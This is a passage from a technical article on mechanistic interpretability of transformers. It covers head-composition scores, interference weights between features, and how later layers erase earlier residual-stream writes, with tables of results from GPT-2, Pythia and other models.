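To compare the scores, the researchers labelled 36 of the 144 heads as belonging to the known types in the indirect-object circuit, including previous-token and induction heads. They ranked all pairs by each score and measured how early the labelled heads appeared. Their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels. The kernel averaged 0.395 over the three channels and C averaged 0.265, which is hardly better than random. The kernel also did better in two other small models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct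 (0.251 against 0.190).

A score can do well on this test by connecting any heads on the list, whether or not the particular link is real. The kernel did worst on values, where it could have been most useful. Only one of its 20 highest scores for values was for a pair of labelled heads, from head 10.0 to head 11.3. The link from the duplicate-token head to the S-inhibition heads was not among the 20. *Talking Heads* traced that link to two pieces out of 64, and two directions barely change an overlap that is already above 5 by chance.

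The kernel did lead to one discovery about head 4.7 in GPT-2 small, which had high scores with many earlier writers and later readers. When Yamagiwa and colleagues ran the model, they found that this head attends almost entirely to the current position. It seems to copy what it reads back into the stream for later heads. The stream already carries that information forward, and they could not say what the copy adds.

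### What the score should count

Yamagiwa and colleagues also object that C changes substantially under a standard clean-up of the weights that doesn't alter the model's output. Part of this clean-up folds the mean subtraction in layer normalisation into the weights. Suppose a head writes along (3, 1, 2) in a stream of width 3, and a later head reads along (0, 0, 1). The cosine is 0.53, which looks like a strong link. Subtracting the mean of 2 turns the write into (1, −1, 0), so the correct score is zero. Wang applies this step before computing any scores, so values of C from different papers may not be comparable. The kernel also depends on this step, because the subspaces change too.

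Wang defends the use of gains. A head's key matrix may read a direction that its queries never match, so the direction has no effect on where the head attends. Its gain in the QK matrix is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to C, but the kernel depends only on the key matrix and counts the direction in full. Both positions are reasonable. Gains show how strongly a head handles a direction, but the S-inhibition heads have their largest gains on something that has little effect on 9.9. The kernel has the opposite problem, because it gives a useless direction the same weight as an important one.

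### Scoring every pair in a model

Wang mapped seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. He calls a pair *super-coupled* if its C² is at least 2 standard deviations above chance and *avoidant* if it is at least 2 below.

| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
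| GPT-2 small, trained | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-6.9B, trained | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Averaged over the three channels, 70% to 89% of head pairs in each model score far above or below chance, so training clearly arranges the heads. In Pythia-160m the coupling appeared within the first 1,000 steps, and the avoidance developed mostly afterwards. But since most pairs pass this test, it doesn't show which links a model uses. Many pairs may score high simply because heads favour the same busy part of the stream. The label "avoidant" could also mislead, since a pair with one perfect channel and no overlap in the other two would score about 40 standard deviations below chance.

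Models such as Pythia pose a further difficulty because their heads rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between two positions. This scheme, called rotary embedding, makes the effective QK matrix different at each distance. Merullo and colleagues list this as an obstacle to computing K- and Q-composition scores. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, so for these models it is exact only when a head attends to its own position.

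To pick out individual links, Wang compares each pair with others of its own kind, meaning the same channel and the same number of layers between writer and reader. The comparison uses the median of that group and a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort:

```
z = (C − median) / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)
```

A correction for testing many pairs at once is then meant to keep false discoveries to at most 5%. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 possible links between heads passed, or 3.7%. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, 61% of these links would have failed, because the strongest links inflate the standard deviation they are measured against. A false discovery here is a pair that passes despite being typical of its group, so the 5% doesn't limit how many of the passing links the model leaves unused.

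### Removing a community of heads

Wang grouped the linked heads into communities, sets with more links among themselves than expected in a random graph. GPT-2 small had five. One had 30 heads spread over many layers, including all five main induction heads and two of the three name movers. To test whether these heads work together, Wang froze the outputs of all 30 at their average values and ran the model on 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. An intact model predicts the copy far better than the original. Freezing the community removed 94.7% of this advantage. Freezing random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9%.

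The comparison is less decisive than it looks because Wang chose this community for its five induction heads, which were identified by running the model. Those five alone account for 60.8% of the advantage, and random sets would rarely include more than one or two of them. The rest of the community is a better test of the map. None of the other 25 heads had qualified as a main induction head, yet together they accounted for 72.9%, compared with 2.8% for their own random controls. Previous-token head 4.11 accounted for only 1.9% by itself and the remaining 24 for 13.5%, so these heads can evidently compensate for one another. Here the weights led to heads that a behavioural test would have missed.

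The experiment is harder to interpret in other models.

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying advantage removed | Random heads, same layers | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
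| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The GPT-2 medium results support the map best. The model's five main induction heads account for only 4.7% of the advantage, but the community accounts for nearly all of it. In GPT-Neo almost any removal breaks copying, and Wang does not count that model as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B the community is so large that the controls from the same layers had to reuse 222 of its heads, which explains the controls' 90.5%. Identifying a set of 443 heads also gives little information about which heads read from which. Wang ablated no other communities, so their functions are unknown.

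### Two directions that every component shares

Wang also used the map to look for directions that matter to the whole network. The total for a direction v in the stream is the sum of its squared C with every matrix through which a head reads or writes, and with the embedding, unembedding and any position matrix. The directions with the largest totals are the eigenvectors of a single d × d matrix. From the top ten, Wang kept the two that overlapped most with the model's position information relative to its token information, reasoning that induction depends on position. Removing these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding cut the copying advantage by 82% to 96% in six models, and Wang calls them an induction-critical subspace.

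| Model | Copying advantage removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 nats |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 nats |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 nats |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 nats |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 nats |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 nats |

The last column is evidence against the name. A rise in loss of 1.3 nats means that the right next token gets, on average, about a quarter of its former probability. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so a rise of 8 to 10 nats removes most of the Pythia models' ability to predict text. Overwriting a program's stack pointer, the register that functions use to find their local data, would also stop the program from copying data, but that would not show that the register exists for copying.

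The effect was more specific to copying in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 large, the loss on the first block of random tokens hardly changed, from 12.54 to 12.48 nats, while the loss on the copy rose from 0.26 to 10.25. Removing two random directions barely affected copying or text in any of the six models, so the method does find directions that many components depend on. For the Pythia models, though, it can't find them from the weights alone, because these models have no position matrix. Wang estimated one by running the models on random tokens and averaging the residual stream at each position.

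### Links between neurons

The shared direction is not a problem for neurons, because C for two neurons is the absolute value of a single cosine, and its chance distribution is known exactly. In GPT-2 small, Wang compared all 622,854,144 pairs in which the writing neuron is in an earlier layer than the reading neuron.

| Cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
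| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.30 | about 10⁻⁸ | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | about 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

Wang calls the 2,066 pairs with a cosine above 0.5 *wires*, and the largest cosine was 0.89. Larger models also have wires. For example, Pythia-6.9B has 1,837 among its 133 billion neuron pairs. Most pairs closely follow the chance distribution, so wires are rare exceptions that training must have produced.

Whether the model uses these wires is less certain. On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. So most wires can't be connecting neurons that are never active together. But two neurons can be active together because both respond to the same word, and the correlation doesn't show how much of the later neuron's input came from the earlier one. That amount also depends on the lengths of the two directions, which C divides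 out. If the earlier neuron writes very little and the later one reads very weakly, the link between them is negligible even at a cosine of 0.6.

Wang accepts the general point, and lists as the map's first limitation that it charts "potential connectivity, not traffic".

One experiment does connect neuron scores to use. Wang ranked every neuron in GPT-2 small by its combined squared C with the five main induction heads, through keys, queries and values, and froze the highest-ranked ones at their average activation. Freezing the top 100 made almost no difference to copying. Freezing the top 1,000 (2.7% of all neurons) removed 19.5% of the copying advantage, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers, and raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.11 nats. In Pythia-160m the same procedure removed 37.1%, compared with 5.1% for random neurons, but raised the text loss by 1.42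 nats. The ranking therefore identifies a population of neurons that matters to the induction heads, but doesn't establish that any particular neuron in it does.

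## Whether circuit links can be told from interference

If heads and neurons each carry several signals, using them as endpoints could explain the weak match between weight scores and real use. But even with a perfect list of features, each with one write direction and one read direction, the virtual weights between features would still be hard to interpret, because all the features share the same narrow stream.

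### Why unrelated features get links

Suppose feature s writes along d_s and a later feature t reads along e_t. The virtual weight from s to t is e_t · d_s, which is zero only if the two directions are orthogonal. For n writers and n readers, these weights form an n × n matrix whose rank, as with stored features, is at most d.

Suppose the model needs only n links, one from each writer to its own reader, all with weight 1. These links form the table's diagonal. If n is larger than d, the other entries can't all be zero. By a standard inequality, the square of the diagonal's sum in any table of rank d is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. The diagonal adds up to n, so the squared entries must add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n of that, and the other entries must contribute the rest. For 10,000 features in a stream of width 768, the squared weights of the roughly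 100 million links the model doesn't need must add up to at least 120,000. Their root mean square size is therefore at least about 0.035, even if the read and write directions differ.

A needed link with weight 1 would stand out against 0.035. But useful links in a trained model vary in strength, and size alone can't distinguish a useful link of 0.03 from 100 million accidental ones. Links may also be harder to pack than features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, for certain families of simple logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

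Alias analysis of binaries also reports false links, but a more precise analysis could remove them. Closer analysis cannot remove an accidental virtual weight, because the network really contains it. When the source feature fires, its write shifts the target's input. An analyst can only ask whether the link matters. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) therefore defines an *interference weight* as a virtual weight between interpretable units that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

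### A toy model with known links

Reliably telling circuit links from interference requires a network whose intended links are known. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reused the small network from the 2022 toy-model paper. The network compresses features into a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. They treated it as a circuit that should copy each feature to itself, so the matrix WᵀW contains its virtual weights and only the diagonal ones are intended. They trained two copies from different random seeds, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The diagonal weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the off-diagonal weights in one copy didn't predict those in the other.

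In that network an analyst could get a long way by ignoring small weights. A harder version has to approximate

```
y = ReLU(A x + v)
```

where A is a fixed matrix of links between 128 input and 128 output features, and every entry of v is −0.1. Information has to pass through 16 dimensions. A consists of eight blocks of 16 features with no links between blocks, and within a block about one entry in ten is nonzero, with a value between 0 and 1. So the network needs roughly 205 of its 16,384 possible links. After training, many needed links are no larger than the accidental ones.

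Olah and his co-authors propose two definitions of interference. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is the weight the network would have without the narrow layer. One could find the ideal values by turning every virtual weight into a free parameter and training them all. Under the second, a virtual weight is entirely interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a virtual weight is 0.8, its ideal value is 0.5, and removing it raises the loss. Then 0.3 of it is interference by the first definition, but all of it is useful by the second. A drawback of the first definition is that retraining may add links that the original network never learned to represent.

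Neither definition is practical for a large model. With 10 million features there are 100 trillion pairs to train or to remove one by one, and Olah and colleagues suspect that a full account of a model may need billions of features. They therefore tried substitutes that take less computation, such as the size of the weight or how often its two features are active together, and checked them against the measured effect on the loss. The substitutes did much better when judged by how much of the total benefit they recovered than by how many of the needed weights they found, so the weights they miss must mostly be minor.

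A more ambitious idea is to recover the original links mathematically, as compressed sensing recovers a sparse signal from few measurements. That requires the stored weights to be a sum of the original ones, which Olah and his co-authors doubt. Suppose a network must double each of two features, and it stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas adding the weights for the two tasks would give 4. They present all of this as preliminary work in which readers should have low confidence.

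In a further experiment, the researchers gave the network two sets of 100 features, such that features from different sets never occurred together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This suggests looking for interference between features that never occur together, because large accidental links between them don't increase the training loss.

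### Counting only links that carry something

Features that are never active together can't influence each other, so one could discount a virtual weight by how often its source and target are active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for an 18-layer language model, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. They calculated each virtual weight by adding up the source's write directions at all layers before the target's layer and taking the dot product with the target's read direction. For a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no obvious connection to games.

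They then multiplied each virtual weight V by statistics of the two features' activations, a_s for the source and a_t for the target, averaged over a large body of text:

```
ERA   = V × average of (a_s, counted only where a_t > 0)
TWERA = V × average of (a_s a_t) / average of a_t
```

*Expected residual attribution*, or ERA, is the average amount that the source adds to the target's input while the target is active. The *target-weighted* form gives more weight to text where the target is strongly active, because the target often activates weakly on a mixture of unrelated things. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and the target's activation is 2 on the first, 8 on the second and 0 on the rest. Four sources are each active on one token.

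| Source | Virtual weight | Active on | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Token 3, at 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | Token 2, at 4 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.3 | Token 1, at 4 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.02 | Token 2, at 40 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

A has by far the largest weight but is never active with the target, so it drops out under both scores. B and C have the same ERA, but B has the higher TWERA because it is active when the target is strongest. For the game feature, ranking by TWERA removed many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, such as another feature that names games.

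Source D has a tiny virtual weight, but a large activation makes its TWERA two thirds as high as B's. Ameisen and colleagues saw many cases like this and concluded that the activation statistics remove the large accidental links and also change which of the other links rank highest. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the scores depend on the text used to compute them, so they no longer describe the weights alone. The objection is fair, but a def-use chain is also meant to show what a reader receives, and on that text the target does receive something from D.

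Both scores have a more serious problem with inhibition. A source that reliably switches the target off is never active at the same time as the target, so the link's ERA is zero, as if the link had no effect. Both scores cover only writes that stay at one position, because the contribution of a write moved by an attention head also depends on the attention pattern.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how often large weights go unused. They sampled 1,000 features that are active on addition problems and followed all their links over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial share connected features that were never active together. They don't treat this as proof of interference, because the links might matter on text too rare to appear in the sample.

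Another way to avoid the clutter is to study a narrow domain. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, most links made sense. For example, features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" link to features for sums that end in 5. The virtual weights here are raw, with no activation statistics. But the result applies only to addition, and an analyst has to choose the domain before looking for links.

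### A language model small enough to expand

To examine every virtual weight in a language model, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model has a stream of width 256, four attention heads, an MLP layer of 1,024 neurons, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalisation, so every path through it is an exact product of matrices. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features and kept the transcoder's reconstruction error as a correction.

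Each input is either one of 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Multiplying out the matrices gives six families of virtual weights.

| Links | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 = 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits through each head | 4 × 21.0 million = 83.9 million |
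| Inputs to features through each head | 4 × 21.0 million = 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, for each head's attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 = 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

The expanded model has more than 100 times as many weights as the original, all determined by the same 2.9 million numbers. Training could not set them independently, so some must have unwanted values. Tokens and logits have known meanings, so a badly chosen set of features can't explain unwanted links between them.

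### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete words such as ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" follows the token "IN". Each of the three paths to the output favours a different wrong token. The direct path from the current input favours "Mrs", the attention heads favour "ely", and the MLP favours "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high.

The largest weight from "IN" to the logits raises the logit of the token "utions". Since "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, this weight can only make a prediction worse. Turner and his co-authors believe this is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss.

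They scored weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* estimates how far removing a weight would move the model's output probabilities, in either direction. *Helpfulness* is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, which is positive if the model predicts better with the weight than without it. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, whose probability is p_j, the formulas are

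```
effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)
helpfulness   = average of [log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−s w))) + (s w if j is the right token, else 0)]
```

Suppose an input token, with s = 1, has a weight of 4 to a token whose probability is 0.0001 and a weight of 1 to a token whose probability is 0.3. Their effectiveness is 0.0008 and 0.105, so the smaller weight has about 130 times the effect. The large weight raises the logit of a token that other paths have already made nearly impossible. Removing the small weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when its token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 nats when another does, so the weight helps if its token comes next more than 21% of the time. The large weight is harmful if its token never comes next, but it adds only about 0.0001 nats to the loss each time.

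The "utions" weight fits this pattern. It was about a thousandth as effective as the strongest links from "IN". Ranking the links by effectiveness instead of size moved "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place, after "T". The top of the list then consisted of upper-case continuations that fit the text where "IN" occurs.

Ranking by effectiveness helped some units more than others. The largest links of a transcoder feature for Chinese text were already sensible, so the new order changed little. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights raised tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved those weights down but left other harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones.

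Effectiveness takes little enough compute that the researchers calculated it for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. They found it quite similar to an adapted version of expected attribution (ERA), but unlike ERA, it counts only the part of an effect that reaches the output. Helpfulness is a more direct measure but takes much more compute. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so determining the sign of its average helpfulness takes a great deal of text. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness only for samples of the weights, using a billion tokens.

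### Two inputs that cancel

Even if every weight is scored correctly, a reader who follows the links one by one can be misled. One feature in the transcoder fires on newline characters within repeated declarations in code such as Java or TypeScript. Its largest positive links come from position in the text, which seems unrelated to newlines. The link from the newline token is weak, and the links from spaces and other whitespace are strongly negative.

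Information about position reaches the feature directly and through the attention heads. Turner and his co-authors measured both inputs at every position of 271 texts. A linear fit between them has slope −0.993 and explains 91% of the variance, so when the direct input rises by 1, the attention input falls by about 1. Their sum is roughly constant and never exceeds about 30% of what the feature needs to fire. A program can cancel a value in the same way with `add rax, rcx` followed by `sub rax, rcx`. Both instructions use RCX, and a def-use analysis correctly lists two chains, but the final value of RAX doesn't depend on RCX.

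Without the position links, the feature's mechanism is simple. Attention brings in evidence that the text is code, such as an earlier "public" or a closing bracket and semicolon. Newlines and spaces receive similar amounts of this evidence. The negative links from whitespace tokens raise the evidence needed at those tokens, so only the newline passes the threshold. The direct links mainly stop the feature from firing in the wrong places.

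The effectiveness and helpfulness scores both ranked the newline and whitespace links at the top, which pointed the researchers towards this explanation. But both scores measure the effect of removing one weight at a time, so they can't show that two links cancel. Removing either position link leaves the other unopposed, which may look like the loss of something useful. The researchers found the cancellation by adding up the inputs on real text.

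### How many links the model needs

If most virtual weights are interference, an analyst might delete them and read the rest as the model's program. Turner and his co-authors removed weights in increasing order of effectiveness and measured the loss on text held out from training.

| Weights kept | Number | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
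| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing evenly among all tokens. The weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats, and deleting 85% of them loses 1.4% of that reduction. Deleting weights by size did far worse at every level. But the 50 million weights left after the 85% deletion are still 17 times the original model's parameter count. When the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original has parameters, performance suffered badly.

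In a random sample of 7,765 weights, measured to see whether a better ranking could go further, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model needs half its weights, because about 55% of the weights with any effect helped, hardly more than if the signs were random. Many of these effects are also tiny. Divided evenly among the model's weights, the 4.94 nats would come to about 0.000000015 nats per weight.

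Turner and his co-authors found that 2.43% of the weights in the sample accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% for 99%. Harmful weights are common, but their total harm was about a thirteenth of the total benefit from the helpful ones. Within each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Keeping 2.43% of the weights would leave about 8 million, nearly three times the size of the original model. A list that long would be easier to work with if each entry made sense, but it would still describe a model with only one layer. The helpfulness figures come from removing one weight at a time, and the effects may not add up when millions are removed at once.

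### The filter or the basis

Turner and his co-authors suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would prune much better. They attribute this to the *basis*, meaning the choice of tokens, positions and transcoder features as endpoints. Their results support the suspicion. A perfect ranking by helpfulness would keep 99% of the benefit with 13.6% of the weights, while ranking by effectiveness keeps 98.6% of the model's 4.94 nats with 15%. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but they show that a better filter could remove few additional weights at that level of accuracy.

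The case against them comes from the toy model with known links. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rebuilt it and trained a score for every virtual weight. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights, turns down the rest, and adjusts the scores to lower the loss, so the scores are learned jointly. To reproduce the original behaviour reliably, the researchers had to keep the matrix that compresses the features fixed at its random starting values.

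The learned scores did far better than weight size, ERA, TWERA or frequency of joint activation. When Arora and colleagues deleted everything outside the top k, the remaining network could reach a lower loss than the complete one, because some of the deleted weights were harmful. A filter that accounts for combinations can therefore beat one that scores each weight alone. But the toy model, unlike any language model, is built so that its endpoints are the features of the task, and only about 1% of the links between them are real. A good filter can find a sparse set of links only if one exists in the chosen basis. The result also covers only 16,384 weights, so it doesn't show how much a learned filter would gain among 331 million.

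The choice of basis can greatly change the number of links. Suppose 50 tokens end words and each raises the same 100 tokens that begin new ones. With tokens as endpoints, that is 5,000 links. Adding one unit for "a word has just ended" reduces this to 150, with 50 links into the unit and 100 out of it. The computation is the same, but no filter can shrink the first set without removing useful links. Turner and his co-authors give this kind of grouping as an example of what their basis may lack. They also note that several of their transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and that the four attention heads probably mix several functions.

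Their argument doesn't show that a sparse basis exists. A model may simply do many small things that have no short description. Some of the clutter could also come from short training, since the run covered only about 98 million tokens and the loss was still falling at the end. In Olah and his co-authors' first toy model, the accidental weights became more structured after longer training.

Turner and his co-authors say one would recognise a better basis by finding that the vast majority of its virtual weights are ineffective or harmful and only a small set are helpful. To count as progress in this model, that set would have to contain far fewer than 50 million weights and hold the loss near 3.38 when an analyst deletes all the others at once. The total would also have to stay small after counting any units the new basis adds, because a basis with a unit for every context would have few links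 but too many units to understand.

A plausible label is not enough to tell a circuit link from interference. Shi and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Counting the links that survive joint deletion is a harder test to pass by accident, but a small surviving set can still work differently from the full model, as happened with the pruned circuits in sparse transformers.

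One candidate is the method Braun and colleagues used to split a four-layer language model's matrices into pieces, since the number of pieces in use hardly changed when more were available. Turner and colleagues expect interference there too, because a link computed by multiplying one piece's write direction by another's read direction still passes through the same stream. In any basis, attention scores also compete through the softmax, so an analyst who found every helpful link would still have to work out which one wins on a given text.

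## Whether a later write can end an earlier one

Def-use chains over registers stay short because programs keep overwriting registers. Nothing overwrites the residual stream, but a later component can subtract what an earlier one added. If trained models do this regularly, many links end well before the last layer, and an analyst doesn't have to follow them all the way there.

### Erasing by subtraction

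Suppose a component reads the stream along a direction v of length 1 and writes back minus the amount it read, along the same v. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the stream becomes

```
x'     = x − (v · x) v = (I − v vᵀ) x
v · x' = v · x − (v · x)(v · v) = 0
```

The matrix I − v vᵀ is a projection that removes whatever the stream held along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. A later reader along v gets zero, no matter which components had written there. This does to the direction v what `mov rax, 0` does to a register, except that `mov` overwrites the old value without reading it, while a component has to read the value in order to subtract it. The component that erases a write therefore also uses it.

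A pair of ReLU neurons can erase v. One reads v and writes −v, which removes positive amounts of v, and the other reads −v and writes v, which removes negative amounts. An attention head can erase v if it attends only to its own position and its OV matrix maps v to −v, making v an eigenvector with eigenvalue −1.

Layer normalisation makes an exact result unlikely in either case. Suppose the stream holds 5 along v and the divisor is 2. The component reads 2.5, so it has to write −2 for each unit it reads to cancel the 5. At another position, where the stream also holds 5 but the divisor is 2.5, the component reads 2 and writes −4 with the same weights, which leaves 1.

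Heads also rarely attend to a single position. If a head with eigenvalue −1 puts 0.7 of its attention on its own token, where the stream holds 5 along v, it subtracts 3.5 and leaves 1.5. The other 0.3 of its attention adds the negative of what other positions hold along v, scaled by the attention on each.

| Average amount along v at the other positions | What remains at this position |
|---|---|
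| 0 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 − 3.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 − 3.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
| 10 | 5 − 3.5 − 3 = −1.5 |

If every position holds the same amount of the component an attention head is erasing, the head erases it completely, no matter which positions it attends to. Otherwise, the result now depends on writes at other positions, so the head shortens one def-use chain and starts others.

Erasing v also changes every feature that overlaps with it. In the earlier example, "cat" writes along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). If only "happy" is present, in amount 1, a component that erases (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), and reading along the "happy" direction gives 0.64 instead of 1. A feature whose cosine with v is c keeps 1 − c² of its reading. For two random directions in a stream of width 768, the loss is only about 0.13%, but erasing 100 random directions removes about 13% of every other feature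 on average. A component can avoid changing "happy" by reading along (1, −0.75), which ignores "happy", and still writing along (−1, 0). As with reading features, this can't be exact for more features than the stream has dimensions.

### Weights that point to erasure

Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2021 that some components free up limited space in the residual stream by deleting information from it. They had seen MLP neurons with nearly opposite read and write directions, and attention heads that attended mainly to the present token and had OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues. They called these observations hints and added that such components might delete information only in some cases.

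*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) uses the term *depletion* for neurons that reduce a direction they read. Judging by its weights, one such neuron activates when the stream contains evidence both for and against "again" as the next word, and then reduces the "again" direction. The paper's hypothesis is that the neuron corrects interference from superposition. Because directions overlap, unrelated features can push the stream away from "again", and the neuron would cancel that accidental push. If so, it corrects a false reading rather than ending a real definition, but the weights alone aren't enough to tell which happens on a given text.

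### Six heads that erase one

A test of erasure needs a known writer, a measure of how much of its write remains, and a way to cut the link to the suspected eraser. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) met these requirements in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, using a four-layer model with a stream of width 512. They measured what remained with the projection ratio, which is the dot product of the stream with a component's output, divided by the squared length of that output. The ratio is 1 when the stream contains the whole output and 0 when it contains none. On 300 samples of training text, the output of one head in layer 0 (counting from zero) stood out.

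| Point in the network | Ratio, ordinary run | Ratio, link to the erasing heads cut |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| After the attention heads of layer 0 | about 1 | about 1 |
| After layer 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| After the attention heads of layer 2 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the writing head's output. For the last column, the researchers subtracted that output from only the value inputs of these six heads. Most of the erasure disappeared, so the six heads were responding to the write itself. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, which suggests that other components also contribute to the erasure.

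The composition score C is computed from norms, which ignore sign, so a head that deletes an earlier write can have the same score as one that doubles it. An analyst reading chains from the weights would have to check the direction of the matrix product as well as its size.

Erasure also makes the results of *direct logit attribution* misleading. This common method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to see which next tokens the output favours, assuming that the output survives to the end. Janiak and colleagues compared the writing head's apparent effect on the model's top two predictions with the effect of the part of the erasers' output that came from that head. The two effects had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasers cancelled about 61% of the apparent effect.

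They then wrote prompts to exploit the error. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives a higher probability to "bottom" than to "top", and direct logit attribution attributes part of this difference to the writing head. When they replaced that head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its supposed contribution hardly changed, so the head can't have been using the prompt. The same replacement strongly affected other heads that the method had credited.

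The output depends very little on the text, which may help explain how the erasure works. A write that is nearly the same at every position resembles the row of the table above where everything cancels, so six heads with different attention patterns could still remove it. Janiak and colleagues studied only one head in one model, and a constant write like this may be easier to erase than one that varies.

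### Layers that partly undo the layer before

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They added up everything each layer writes at a token and measured the cosine between different layers' totals, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the writes of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly at right angles or slightly aligned. The other two families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, did not have this pattern.

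In a stream of width 4,096, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But if the two writes have equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means the later one removes only a fifth of the earlier one, compared with nine tenths in the four-layer model.

Two writes can also oppose each other because both respond to something earlier. To rule this out, the researchers varied how much of layer i's write reached layer i + 1, from none to double the usual amount. Layer i + 1's opposition to the write grew almost linearly with that amount.

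They also looked for directions that the next layer removes completely. For Llama 3.1 8B, they computed how layer i + 1 responds to a small change in its input at the same token, and split this response by direction. Each direction has a number λ, the amount the layer adds along it for every extra unit already there. At λ = −1 the layer cancels the whole unit, as in the projection. For the 50 directions in which the earlier write was strongest, λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the next layer cancels some of what it receives and amplifies some of the rest. Where neighbouring layers did not oppose each other, λ clustered at zero.

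The values near −1 are the closest thing to a kill in a full-sized language model, although those 50 directions account for only a little over 15% of the earlier write's squared length. The measurement also applies only to small changes around one input, and a layer that cancels one direction may write along other directions at the same time.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidates and the next removes the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next, after attending to the earlier digits, would remove all but the right one. They did not test this, but it fits their finding that reversals are more frequent at newlines and numbers, whose meaning depends on the context, than at words such as "sustainability". If they are right, a feature extracted between two layers may last for only one layer.

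### Erasing a prediction under a condition

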